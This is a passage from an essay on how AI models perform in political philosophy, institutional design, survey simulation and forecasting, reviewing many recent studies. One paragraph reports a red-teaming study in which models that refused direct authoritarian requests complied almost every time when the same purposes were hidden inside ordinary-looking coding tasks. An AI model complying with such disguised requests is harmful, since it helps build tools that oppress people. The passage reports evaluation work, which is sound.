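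Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties for all. They would allow social and economic inequalities only if everyone had a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities most benefited the worst off. He calls this last condition the difference principle. Nozick thinks people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received through voluntary transfers, so he denies that justice requires any particular distribution.

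Asghari and Biały asked seven models, most of them among the leading open models of December 2024, to imagine a world of sentient two-dimensional shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape can influence how many angles it has. The models had to explain what would make this world just according to Rawls, and then according to Nozick. The researchers found no earlier discussion of such a case online, so the models probably couldn't copy an answer.

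They marked each response for recalling the theory, applying it to the shapes and reflecting on its own answer.

| Models that succeeded, out of seven | Rawls | Nozick |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 7 | 4, and 1 partly |
| Application | 5, and 1 partly | 4 |
| Reflection | 1 | 1 |

Some of the mistakes were clear. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, credited Nozick with a principle associated with Rawls, that a society should do as well as possible for its worst-off members. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, described Nozick's theory as "justice as fairness", which is Rawls's name for his own. Both models also misread the scenario as one in which shapes with fewer angles are worse off.

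Rawls may have been easier for the models because his work was more familiar to them. Asghari and Biały measured four models' perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier for a model to predict. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A famous passage by Rawls scored between 2.3 and 4.0, and one by Nozick between 3.2 and 13.9. A quotation from one of the researchers' colleagues, which was probably not in the models' training data, scored at least 140.

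Only QwQ-32B-preview, an experimental Alibaba model built for reasoning, succeeded at all three levels for both philosophers. It first proposed compensating shapes with more angles. It then revised this, noting that Rawls permits some inequalities and suggesting that the triangles' advantage might be acceptable if a council of triangles made policies that helped pentagons and hexagons. Reasoning training is supposed to encourage this kind of self-correction, so the result gives some support to the idea that such training transfers to political theory. But the result comes from one model, and the others may have been able to reflect but not done so because the prompt didn't ask for it. Asghari and Biały also acknowledge that a conversational style can make a response seem more thoughtful.

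The suggestion about a council of triangles may also misapply Rawls. He gives fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle, so a benefit to pentagons can't justify denying them a fair chance of office. But he allows people with more talent for a position to have a better chance of getting it. The triangles' advantage might therefore be fair if having few angles makes a shape a better councillor, but not if it works more like a hereditary title. The prompt doesn't specify which is the case, so two experts on Rawls could reasonably give the same answer different marks. Asghari and Biały marked answers against their own understanding of the theories.

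Current models would probably avoid most of the simpler errors, since the seven models tested all date from 2024. But even a perfect score would only show that a model can work out what Rawls or Nozick would have thought, and a political theorist also has to ask which of them is right.

### Can a model's judgments count?

Rawls also gave the best-known account of how people can justify a moral principle without an answer key. They start with considered judgments, such as the judgment that slavery is unjust. These are moral judgments they hold confidently and have made calmly, without a personal stake in the answer. They then look for principles that fit these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure on reflection. If their principles and judgments come to fit together, they have reached what Rawls calls reflective equilibrium.

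Suppose a theorist starts with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. This would give people around the world a vote in American elections. She is more confident that a country's people may choose their own government than she is in the principle, so she narrows it to those who have to obey the country's laws. The new principle implies that foreigners who have lived in a country for decades should be able to vote there. She had thought that only citizens should, but she can find no good reason to exclude people who live under the same laws for life, so this time she changes her judgment rather than the principle.

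Critics object that people who start with different judgments may end with different principles, and that a confident prejudice can survive the process. Rawls partly answers this by asking people to also consider rival theories and the arguments for them. That makes a prejudice harder to keep, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone will agree.

A model can clearly help with this by working out what a principle implies, finding awkward cases and presenting theories that the theorist hasn't considered. It is less clear whether the model's own verdicts should count as considered judgments.

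In some ways a model seems well suited to judging cases in political theory. It has no voting rights to lose, and doesn't make hasty judgments out of tiredness or fear. Researchers can also give it the same case hundreds of times in different words, which they could never do with a person, and disregard any judgment that changes with the wording.

But a model's stable verdict may come from how often people have written the same thing, or from what human raters preferred during training. A model's verdict that slavery is unjust probably repeats a conclusion people have already reached. If a theorist adds this verdict to the human judgments it came from, she counts some of the same evidence twice. A verdict that departed from both the training text and the raters' preferences would be more independent, but the theorist would need a way to tell whether it was a moral insight or an error.

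The theorist can avoid this problem by treating the model's verdict as a reason to reconsider her own judgment, as she might treat a good colleague's. If the verdict is that long-term foreign residents should be able to vote, she can ask the model for reasons. If they persuade her, she brings her own revised judgment into the reflective equilibrium. She then doesn't have to decide whether the model has a sense of justice.

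### Taking a moral claim on someone else's word

Moral testimony is one person telling another that a moral claim is true. Philosophers disagree about whether people should accept a moral claim on that basis alone. Taking a medicine because a doctor says it works seems sensible, but it seems odder to stop eating meat only because a wise friend says it's wrong, without knowing why.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath asks why deferring to others on moral questions should seem odd. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others, and the rest of us could learn from them. One explanation is that we can't independently check who those people are. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but to check a supposed moral expert, we have to rely on our own moral judgments. Similarly, a developer can measure how often a model is right about mathematics,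 but can't measure how often it is right about justice without first assuming some of the answers.

Alison Hills argues that a person who accepts a moral claim on trust, even from a reliable source, may lack moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why the claim is true and to apply the reasons to new cases. Someone who keeps a promise only because a friend said to does the right thing without understanding why it is right. People who make political decisions also have to justify them to others. An official who fined people for not voting only because a model recommended it could not explain to those who objected why the fine was justified.

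Other philosophers, such as David Enoch, defend moral deference. Relying on your own judgment puts other people at greater risk when a decision could seriously wrong them and you know that someone else is more likely to judge it correctly. This argument seems right when the decision is urgent and the other person's reliability is clear. It gives much less support to deferring to a model, because nobody has established that models are more reliable than people on disputed moral questions.

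Readers who can follow a model's argument don't need to establish whether the model is trustworthy. If a model outputs only the conclusion that compulsory voting is unjust, a reader's confidence in that conclusion can only come from trust in the model. But if the model produces a valid argument with four premises, and the reader is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one premise is false is at most 4 × 5% = 20%. The reader should then be at least 80% sure of the conclusion, whoever wrote the argument.

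The reader still has to trust the model for some things. She may not have time to check its quotations or facts, and she may miss a flaw in fluent prose, as models have done when scoring philosophical critiques. The model may also have left out good objections that would have made her less than 95% sure of a premise. Since a model can argue for almost any conclusion, she should ask it for the best case on the other side before relying on the 80%.

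### Can a model produce a new concept?

Another common reply to Mounk was that Claude had only joined the familiar ideas that companies can resemble governments and that technology companies influence what people know. Some sceptics think language models will never do more than this in social theory. They accept that models can find patterns and combine existing ideas, but doubt that they can produce a concept like the economist Albert Hirschman's exit and voice.

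In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman observed that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave or complain. Everyone already knew this, but he showed that the two responses affect each other. If the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people who would have complained most effectively, and may get worse. Competition, which economists usually expect to improve organisations, can therefore make it easier for a bad one to stay bad. The sceptics argue that a model can't produce this kind of new insight into familiar facts, because it works only with ideas already in its training data.

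A mathematical result from 2026 has weakened that argument. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, as the number of points on a plane grows, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster. A model from OpenAI disproved this with ideas from algebraic number theory, which few specialists in this kind of geometry knew well. The ideas already existed, but nobody had combined them in this way. A model can therefore discover something important by recombining what people already know.

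Sceptics can reply that this was a search for a counterexample, a task that suits a computer. The Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in November is harder to dismiss, because it proved a conjecture instead of refuting one. But in both cases somebody had already stated the question, and a fixed procedure could check the answer. Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen's "condensed sets" are a better comparison for Hirschman's work. The two mathematicians proposed them to replace some basic definitions in topology and make the field work better with other branches of mathematics. Another mathematician described them as solving "a problem we didn't know we had". Proofs of famous conjectures don't show that a model can find a problem like that.

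But Hirschman also combined existing ideas. He took exit from economics, where dissatisfied customers buy from someone else, and voice from politics, where dissatisfied citizens protest. His achievement was to see what followed from putting them together. So a model's concept can combine existing ideas and still be original, if the combination explains something that its parts didn't.

Claude's concept of epistemic domination combines Pettit's idea of arbitrary power with control over what people know. It usefully distinguishes companies that answer to nobody from teachers who answer to a school. But until Claude explains how competing companies can dominate people together, the concept adds little to our understanding of its main examples. It is a modest contribution, comparable to many that people publish in journals but much less significant than Hirschman's concepts of exit and voice.

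One paper is a small sample, and Mounk's model is no longer among the newest. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research. Even if they do, it will be hard to tell how original they are, because current models were trained on Hirschman's work and that of the thousands of people who have used his ideas. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1970 and ask it why Nigeria's railways remained so bad when customers could switch to lorries, the puzzle Hirschman started from. But there may be too little such text to train a capable model, and experts would still have to recognise a good answer worded differently from his.

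## Can AI design institutions?

Voting systems, tax codes and procedures for dividing an inheritance are all rules that people live under and can try to exploit. Mechanism design studies which rules will lead self-interested people to a desired outcome, and social choice theory studies how to combine people's preferences into one decision. A designer can prove some things about a rule in advance, for example that it never leaves a large minority unrepresented, but usually has to try the rule on people to find out how they behave under it. Somebody also has to choose what the rule should achieve. AI has made far more progress with the proofs than with finding out how people behave or choosing goals.

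### Three voters and a cycle

Suppose three voters rank three options.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every option loses to another, so majority voting produces a cycle with no winner.

A chair can exploit the cycle to make any option win, just by keeping it out of the first vote. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, the final winner is A, and if it is between A and C, the final winner is B. Voters can exploit the cycle too. When A faces B first, voter 1 can see that C, her last choice, is going to win. If she votes for B even though she prefers A, B reaches the final and beats C, and she gets her second choice.

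Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that other voting rules have the same kind of problem as majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their usual form. A rule must accept any rankings the voters might have. It must always turn them into a single ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the result must rank it higher. No voter may be a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences the result always follows. The result for any two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

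The Borda count, for example, gives up the last one. It awards two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, so A, B and C all tie on three points. If the rankings change to BAC, CAB and BCA, C still has three points but A has two, only because B has moved. No voter has changed their mind about A and C. Letting voters grade the options instead of ranking them is another way out, but then "excellent" has to mean much the same to every voter.

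Computers can check proofs in social choice theory very thoroughly. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow used the proof checker Isabelle to verify two proofs of Arrow's theorem, and found missing cases in some published versions. He also verified the related Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that voter 1's trick is hard to prevent, because when three or more options can win, the only rule that never rewards a false ranking is a dictatorship. A certified proof shows that a designer must give up at least one condition, but it provides no reason to give up one rather than another. Arrow called the conditions "value judgments".

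### A voting rule found by GPT-6 Astra

Suppose 100 voters elect a committee of ten, and each voter approves as many candidates as she likes. Sixty approve only the Red candidates, 30 only the Blue and ten only the Green. If the ten candidates with the most approvals win, Red candidates take every seat. But with ten voters per seat, the 30 Blue voters have a claim to three seats, and they would all prefer three Blue candidates to ten Reds. A committee is in the "core" if no group of voters has a complaint like this. Here, a committee of six Reds, three Blues and one Green is in the core.

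This example is easy because its parties are separate. Researchers had been asking since 2017 whether a core committee always exists when voters' approvals overlap. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that it does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof during a long session in which people repeatedly asked it to improve on its last result. A Lean version of the proof confirms the main theorem.

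The rule gives each voter an imaginary budget of 1, which she can spend on winners she approves or keep in reserve. A committee is in the core if there are payments that meet three limits:

- each voter's reserve is at least as large as her payment to any one winner;
- no winner receives more than the price of a seat, which is ten in this example;
- the supporters of any losing candidate have less than the price of a seat in reserve between them.

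If Red took every seat, the 30 Blue voters would have nobody to pay and would hold 30 in reserve, far above the limit.

The limits rule out a complaint because any group whose members all prefer a rival slate is too small to claim that many seats. We can charge each member her old payment for each existing winner on the slate that she approves, and her whole reserve for each newcomer she approves. She approves more candidates on the slate than on the committee, and her charge for a newcomer is at least as large as her payment for any winner, so her charges total at least 1. The group's total charge is therefore at least its number of members. But no existing winner can collect more than ten, and every newcomer collects less than ten, so the total is below ten times the number of candidates on the slate. The group therefore has fewer than the ten members per seat it would need.

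An election office could publish the payments, and anyone could check with simple arithmetic that no group had a justified complaint. Most voters would find it much harder to understand why the rule chose this core committee over another.

Models have contributed very unevenly to other recent proofs. For *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think first suggested a wrong method and then essentially the right one, but couldn't produce a correct proof. For *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026), Codex and Claude developed the proofs and wrote most of the paper, while people chose which ideas to pursue. *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* (2026), also on fair division, reports that two GPT-6 models spent many hours on its results and failed until the researchers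 supplied new ideas.

Automated reasoning can also show that a promise is impossible to keep. When people divide goods that can't be split, such as the contents of a house, a designer might promise that any envy will disappear if you remove any one item from the envied person's share. *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) presents a case with three people and eight goods in which no division keeps this promise. A SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical constraints, produced the first version, and the final proof is simple enough to check by hand. With three people, the designer can always keep the promise by leaving one item out, so the designer may have to choose between breaking the promise and leaving an item unused.

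People had defined fairness before any of these searches began. Becker and colleagues point out that their result shifts the question from whether core committees exist to which of them to select. The proof also cannot establish that a country should want its seats to match its groups so closely. A parliament with one dominant party represents minorities worse, but voters may find it easier to know which party to blame and to vote it out.

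### Taxes and redistribution by trial and error

The AI Economist, built by researchers at the software company Salesforce, is the best-known early attempt to design a policy by trial and error. In it, simulated workers collect resources, trade and build houses. Each learns to maximize its own utility, which rises with income after tax and falls with labour. A planner sets the tax rates at the start of each tax year, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner learns from the workers' responses as they learn to adapt to its taxes.

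In *The AI Economist* (2020), taxes set by an AI planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. A later paper also titled *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) first tested the planner in a very simple economy, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax rates, and the planner found nearly the same ones. In a richer economy with four workers, the planner beat the formula by 8% on one measure of welfare and 12% on another, but the formula isn't guaranteed to be best there, so the planner's rates can't be checked against a known best answer. These economies are also tiny, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), states that it does not endorse using its simulated policies in actual policymaking.

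In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested rules for dividing a shared fund by having real people play a game. Four players each received some coins and decided how many to put into the fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. If everyone starts with ten coins and the rule divides the fund equally, each player ends up with 16 when they all contribute everything. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 22 and the others get 12.

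The DeepMind researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, and then trained an AI to design a rule that would win the networks' votes. New players tried this rule and another, then voted on which to play again for money.

| Alternative to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Divide the fund equally | 66% |
| Pay players in proportion to the coins they put in | 61% |
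| Pay players in proportion to the share of their own coins they put in | 54.5% |
| Payouts chosen by trained human players | 63% |

The AI's rule was closest to the third alternative, which favours poorer players who give much of what they have, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal games, where one player started with ten coins and the others with two or four each, the AI's rule got 47% against that alternative, a statistical tie.

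DeepMind researchers followed this in 2024 with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which helps a group write a joint statement on a political question. Each member first writes down an opinion. A language model drafts several statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings, shows the group the winning statement, collects criticisms and drafts again. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, a modest advantage, and the groups' views tended to move closer together. However, a statement that everyone endorses can still be vague or false. Arrow's theorem also applies to the voting rule, so the machine's designers had to give up one of Arrow's conditions too.

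### How well do simulated people match real ones?

Experiments with thousands of paid players are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun replacing the players with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a successor to the AI Economist, a language model plays each worker, using an invented biography and a persona that shapes the worker's preferences, and another model proposes the taxes. *TaxAgent* (2025) also simulates households with language models instead of fixed rules. The quality of a tax designed this way is limited by how accurately the models imitate people.

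According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), early work found that models given people's demographic details could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys, but later studies found that they misrepresented the variation among people. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave three open models some of a person's answers to a Taiwanese election survey and asked them to predict the rest. They got 52% right, within six percentage points of a statistical model trained on the same population. Their accuracy was 67% for partisan attitudes but only 23% for sovereignty, the issue where errors would matter most in designing Taiwanese institutions.

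A simulation can reproduce the total support for every proposal and still give individual voters combinations of views that no real voter holds. Suppose half of a town's voters want a new hospital and the tax to pay for it, and the other half want neither. If a simulation generates the two answers independently, half of its voters will want the hospital and half will want the tax, as in the real town. But a quarter will want the hospital without the tax, which no one in the real town wants. A designer who used this simulation to decide whether to put the two proposals on the ballot separately would wrongly take those voters into account.

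Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem in two American surveys. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and calculated the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They then divided the distance within which 95% of the real people fell by the same measure calculated between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated group covers the population as well as another sample of real people would.

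The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other. Lower scores are better, and a program that drew each answer independently, at the rate real people gave it, scored 1.16 and 1.25. A second program, which also used the correlations between answers to pairs of questions, scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both programs had an unfair advantage because they used the real answers. Larger models and longer reasoning sometimes improved the scores, but never enough to match the second program. Some models kept producing typical people, while others produced people unlike anyone in the survey. Both faults matter in institutional design because a new rule may do most harm to people with unusual circumstances or opinions.

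### When people adapt to the rule

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that estimates of how people behave under one policy are a poor guide to how they will behave under another, because the new policy gives them reasons to act differently. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, resembles reflexivity, but it applies even if people don't know any theory, as long as they notice that the rules have changed.

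Koster and colleagues' game illustrates the critique. Contributions rose over the ten rounds when each player's payout depended on their own contribution, but fell when the rule divided the fund equally. A designer who had only watched people play under the first rule would have overestimated the size of the fund under equal division.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the AI Economist avoids the Lucas critique because its workers learn new behaviour as the taxes change. This is true within the simulation, where the workers even learned to lower their taxes by shifting income between years. Suppose a tax takes 50% of the first 50 coins a worker earns in a year and 10% of the rest. A worker who earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 50 in total, but if she earns all 100 in one year, she pays only 30. A planner that trains against such workers can learn to account for this behaviour when it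 sets taxes.

But the simulated workers can't do anything the simulation leaves out, such as moving abroad, hiring an accountant or campaigning for a different tax. They are also rational by design. Koster and colleagues tested whether that matters by training one rule on imitations of people and another on rational players. The second rule paid mostly the three poorer players, and when real people played under it, the richest one soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57% of players preferred the rule trained on imitations. The imitations, though, were based only on how people behaved under earlier rules, so the researchers collected new human data under each new rule and trained again.

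Using AI also gives people a new way to manipulate an institution. In Hall's *Building Political Superintelligence*, a model that advised shareholders how to vote matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse its advice. Companies that knew this would have an incentive to search for wording that produced the advice they wanted.

### Prototypes and staged trials

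Hall proposes that political scientists build working prototypes of political tools and test them. Most quantitative research studies policies that have already been tried, so it provides little evidence about a voting procedure that no government has adopted. Coding agents make prototypes easy to build, and Hall's undergraduates at Stanford spent a quarter building them. He suggests trying AI delegates first in settings where failure would do little damage, such as shareholder votes and school board meetings.

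His lab's results so far are mixed. With a coding agent, he and Thompson built an election-night forecasting dashboard in a couple of hours, after failing to build one for an election four months earlier. In another experiment, he asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing else done. Both projects show that researchers can now build and test prototypes quickly, but they provide little evidence about how people would behave under a new institution, because one forecasts an ordinary election and the other has no human members.

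A staged trial would provide that evidence. A government could choose some districts by lottery to adopt a new rule first, then compare them with the rest before extending it. California's counties switched to universal mail voting at different times, which allowed a comparison without a lottery, but counties that volunteer for a policy may differ from those that don't.

Even a good trial can miss slow adaptation. Suppose 1% of taxpayers use a loophole in the first year, and the number doubles every year. Only 2% will use it in the second year, when a two-year trial ends, but 64% will in the seventh. People may also behave differently if they know a rule is temporary. A company might move its headquarters to avoid a permanent tax, but it is unlikely to move to avoid a two-year one.

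For these reasons, a trial needs a way to reverse the rule even if the first results look good. The simplest is an expiry date, after which the old rule returns unless the legislature votes to keep the new one. This matters most for voting systems, because the people who would have to repeal a new system are the ones who won under it. The government should also write its decision rules in advance, including which results would end the trial early.

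### Who sets the objective?

A trial can show what a rule does, but whether the rule succeeds depends on the objective. Suppose three rules for a four-player game lead to these payouts after the players have adapted.

| Rule | Richest player | Each of the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 8 | 54 |
| Y | 6 | 12 | 42 |
| Z | 15 | 10 | 45 |

Rule X produces the most wealth, Rule Y beats each of the others by three votes to one, and Rule Z is best for whoever ends up worst off. An AI could find the best rule for any of these objectives, but the figures don't show which objective to give it.

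Zheng and colleagues note that the designer of a simulation can choose any objective. One of theirs multiplies equality by productivity. On the 2020 figures, the planner's taxes raise equality by 47% and lower productivity by 11% compared with having no taxes, so the product rises by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). Someone who cared much more about productivity might use an equally precise formula that raises it to the fourth power. By that formula the same taxes make things worse, since 1.47 × 0.89⁴ ≈ 0.92.

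Koster and colleagues tried to avoid imposing their own values by letting players vote, which is an improvement because the people living under a rule get to judge it. The researchers still decided that every vote should count equally, that a bare majority was enough and that only the players could vote. A majority can also treat a minority badly. In their game the richest player had some protection, because a rule that took too much led that player to stop contributing, which shrank the fund for everyone. People who can't withdraw so easily, like taxpayers who can't afford to move, would need protection beyond the vote, such as a constitutional right.

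An AI designer is unlikely to provide that protection by refusing to pursue a bad objective. Hall's lab gave five models 138 requests inspired by the methods of authoritarian governments. Claude and ChatGPT refused every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. When the lab hid the same purposes inside ordinary-looking coding tasks, all five models complied almost every time.

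## How could work without an answer key be validated?

A trial can show how people behave under a new rule, but researchers will never run one for most claims in social science and political theory. They can instead test a claim directly, for example by checking whether a forecast comes true. They can also test a model on questions with known answers and use its record to judge how far to trust it on questions without them. That record is a poor guide if the questions without known answers are also harder.

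### Forecasting experiments and elections

Social science gets new answers regularly, as experiments finish and elections take place. A model that forecasts a result before it exists can't have copied the answer.

In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. They took the difference between the simulated groups as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, about as well as human forecasters' predictions did. But a correlation shows only whether a model puts the effects in roughly the right order and proportion. If every prediction were three times too large, the correlation could still be perfect. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results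 of social science experiments*, the team reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested whether newer models can accurately forecast effect sizes. Vivalt gave six models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomized experiments, and had them forecast the effects without web access. She compared the forecasts with results that first became public after each model's training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the average effect in the other papers was used as the forecast.

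That is impressive, but a typical error of 0.053 standard deviations is still too large for some questions. If 60% of people vote, the standard deviation of voting is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, so the error is 2.6 percentage points. That is larger than the estimated effect of universal mail voting on turnout, which was 2.1 points. A forecast with an error this size could help a government tell a large effect from a small one, but it couldn't be used to check the mail-voting study.

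The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time. A researcher could therefore use wide ranges to identify the experiments most worth running.

These results may overstate the models' forecasting ability. Vivalt's procedure drew 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 papers, but only 1,459 remained after matching and screening. Outcomes that a plan describes clearly and a paper then reports may be the easiest to forecast. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) also cites earlier work in which models had blind spots in predicting the results of field experiments on gender, ethnicity and social norms.

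### Scoring a probability

A forecast of a political event is usually a probability, and the standard way to mark it is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a government will lose its majority. If the government does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

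Forecasters score best on average when they report their uncertainty honestly. If the real chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 90% can expect a worse score of 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

ForecastBench uses forecasts of this kind to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with them. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable every month. Good Judgment, a forecasting company with a stake in the answer, stresses this weakness in *Not So Fast*. On a different leaderboard,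 professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

A more serious objection is that forecasters see the market price on the questions taken from prediction markets. By August, Dominus (2026) had found in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 entrants scored worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. A system could score respectably on these questions by copying the price, and its score would then reflect the market's accuracy rather than the system's own judgment.

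### When the answer leaks

Waiting for events takes time, so researchers often run a backtest, in which they ask a model about past events as if they were still to come. But the training data may already describe the outcome, a problem called leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a vague memory of the outcome makes a model look much more accurate than it is. Suppose that without leakage, a model would have given the winner of an election a 40% chance, for a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

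The usual test for leakage checks whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tried the same comparison on five leading models, using only events from after that date, which the models can't have memorized. Four of the five still did better on the earlier of these events and so looked contaminated. Training data is a better guide to the world just after it ends than a year later, and the test can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from memorization. Comparing the model with one known to be free of leakage can distinguish them, if the two models are otherwise similar enough.

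Search tools can leak answers too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search restricted to pages from before a certain date. It still returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of what happened at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench avoids this problem by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

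### When a better theory predicts worse

Accurate forecasts don't show that a model understands anything, since it could forecast turnout quite well by repeating the figure from the last election. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, raises the opposite problem, that a better theory can at first make less accurate predictions. When Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits in 1543, his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's earth-centred system, which astronomers had been correcting for centuries. A model trained then to prefer the theory with more accurate predictions would have rejected his. Copernicus's theory wasn't simpler either, and it implied that the stars should appear to shift as the earth moves, which nobody measured until 1838.

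One reply is that Copernicus's bad predictions were good evidence that part of his theory was false, but they didn't indicate which part. He had kept circular orbits, and planets don't move in circles. Kepler later got much better predictions by replacing the circles with ellipses. It would have been a mistake to throw out the whole theory because of the errors.

Copernicus's theory also did well on a different kind of prediction. It explained without special adjustments why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and it implied that Venus should have phases like the moon's. Galileo observed Venus's phases in 1610. Patel agrees but points out that Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth, implied the same things. The phases therefore counted against Ptolemy's system but not Brahe's. No one measured the shift in the stars that counted against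 Brahe's system until more than two centuries later.

Patel's objection is strong against using short-term accuracy to reward a model or rank broad theories. A theory of why democracies collapse might need decades of revision before it predicts better than a simple extrapolation. The objection is much weaker for a claim such as "this policy will raise turnout by two points", because that claim is itself a prediction. Most of what AI agents now write about public policy consists of such claims.

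### Asking experts

The Unjournal pays experts to review working papers in economics and social science, and publishes the reviews. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 45 of these papers to GPT-5 Pro, along with the reviewers' instructions. The reviewers and the model rated each paper from 0 to 100 against other recent research in its area.

The human reviewers didn't agree very closely. The rank correlation between two people's overall ratings of the same paper was 0.43, or 0.38 according to a figure in the same study. GPT-5 Pro's correlation with the average human rating was 0.52, but an average is less noisy than one person's rating, which raises the correlation. After correcting for that, Klotzbücher and colleagues get 0.44. With so few papers, the true values could be much higher or lower.

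By this measure GPT-5 Pro agrees with a human reviewer about as well as another human would. It does worse on the ordinary correlation, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. Its correlation with the human average is 0.34, compared with 0.57 between two people. It rated papers about six points higher on average and avoided the extremes, so it would be least useful for picking out the very best and very worst work. Its written criticisms raised nearly all the experts' main concerns on some papers but missed important ones on others, although another language model made that comparison. Some of the papers may also have been in its training data.

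Expert review is a noisy check on whether a study is sound and a very weak check on whether it matters. Human reviewers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.40 on whether the evidence supported a paper's claims and 0.36 on its methods, but only 0.18 on how far it advanced knowledge and 0.13 on its relevance to global priorities.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

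κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the share of cases on which two graders agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Graders who agree 60% of the time when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. They have covered a fifth of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The SnyderBench graders, who didn't consistently agree on which political science questions were better, would presumably score low. In the *TASTE* study of AI safety proposals, agreement rose from 53% to 68%, so if chance is 50%, kappa rose from 0.06 to 0.36.

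Kappa matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two referees who each reject 90% of papers would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17, even though the raw agreement is high.

High agreement can still come from a shared mistake, so the reasons in a review, which authors can act on and readers can judge, are often more useful than its score. Of 57 Unjournal evaluations that Klotzbücher and colleagues tracked, 16 received a formal written reply, and at least five papers show clear evidence of substantial revision in response.

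### Planting errors

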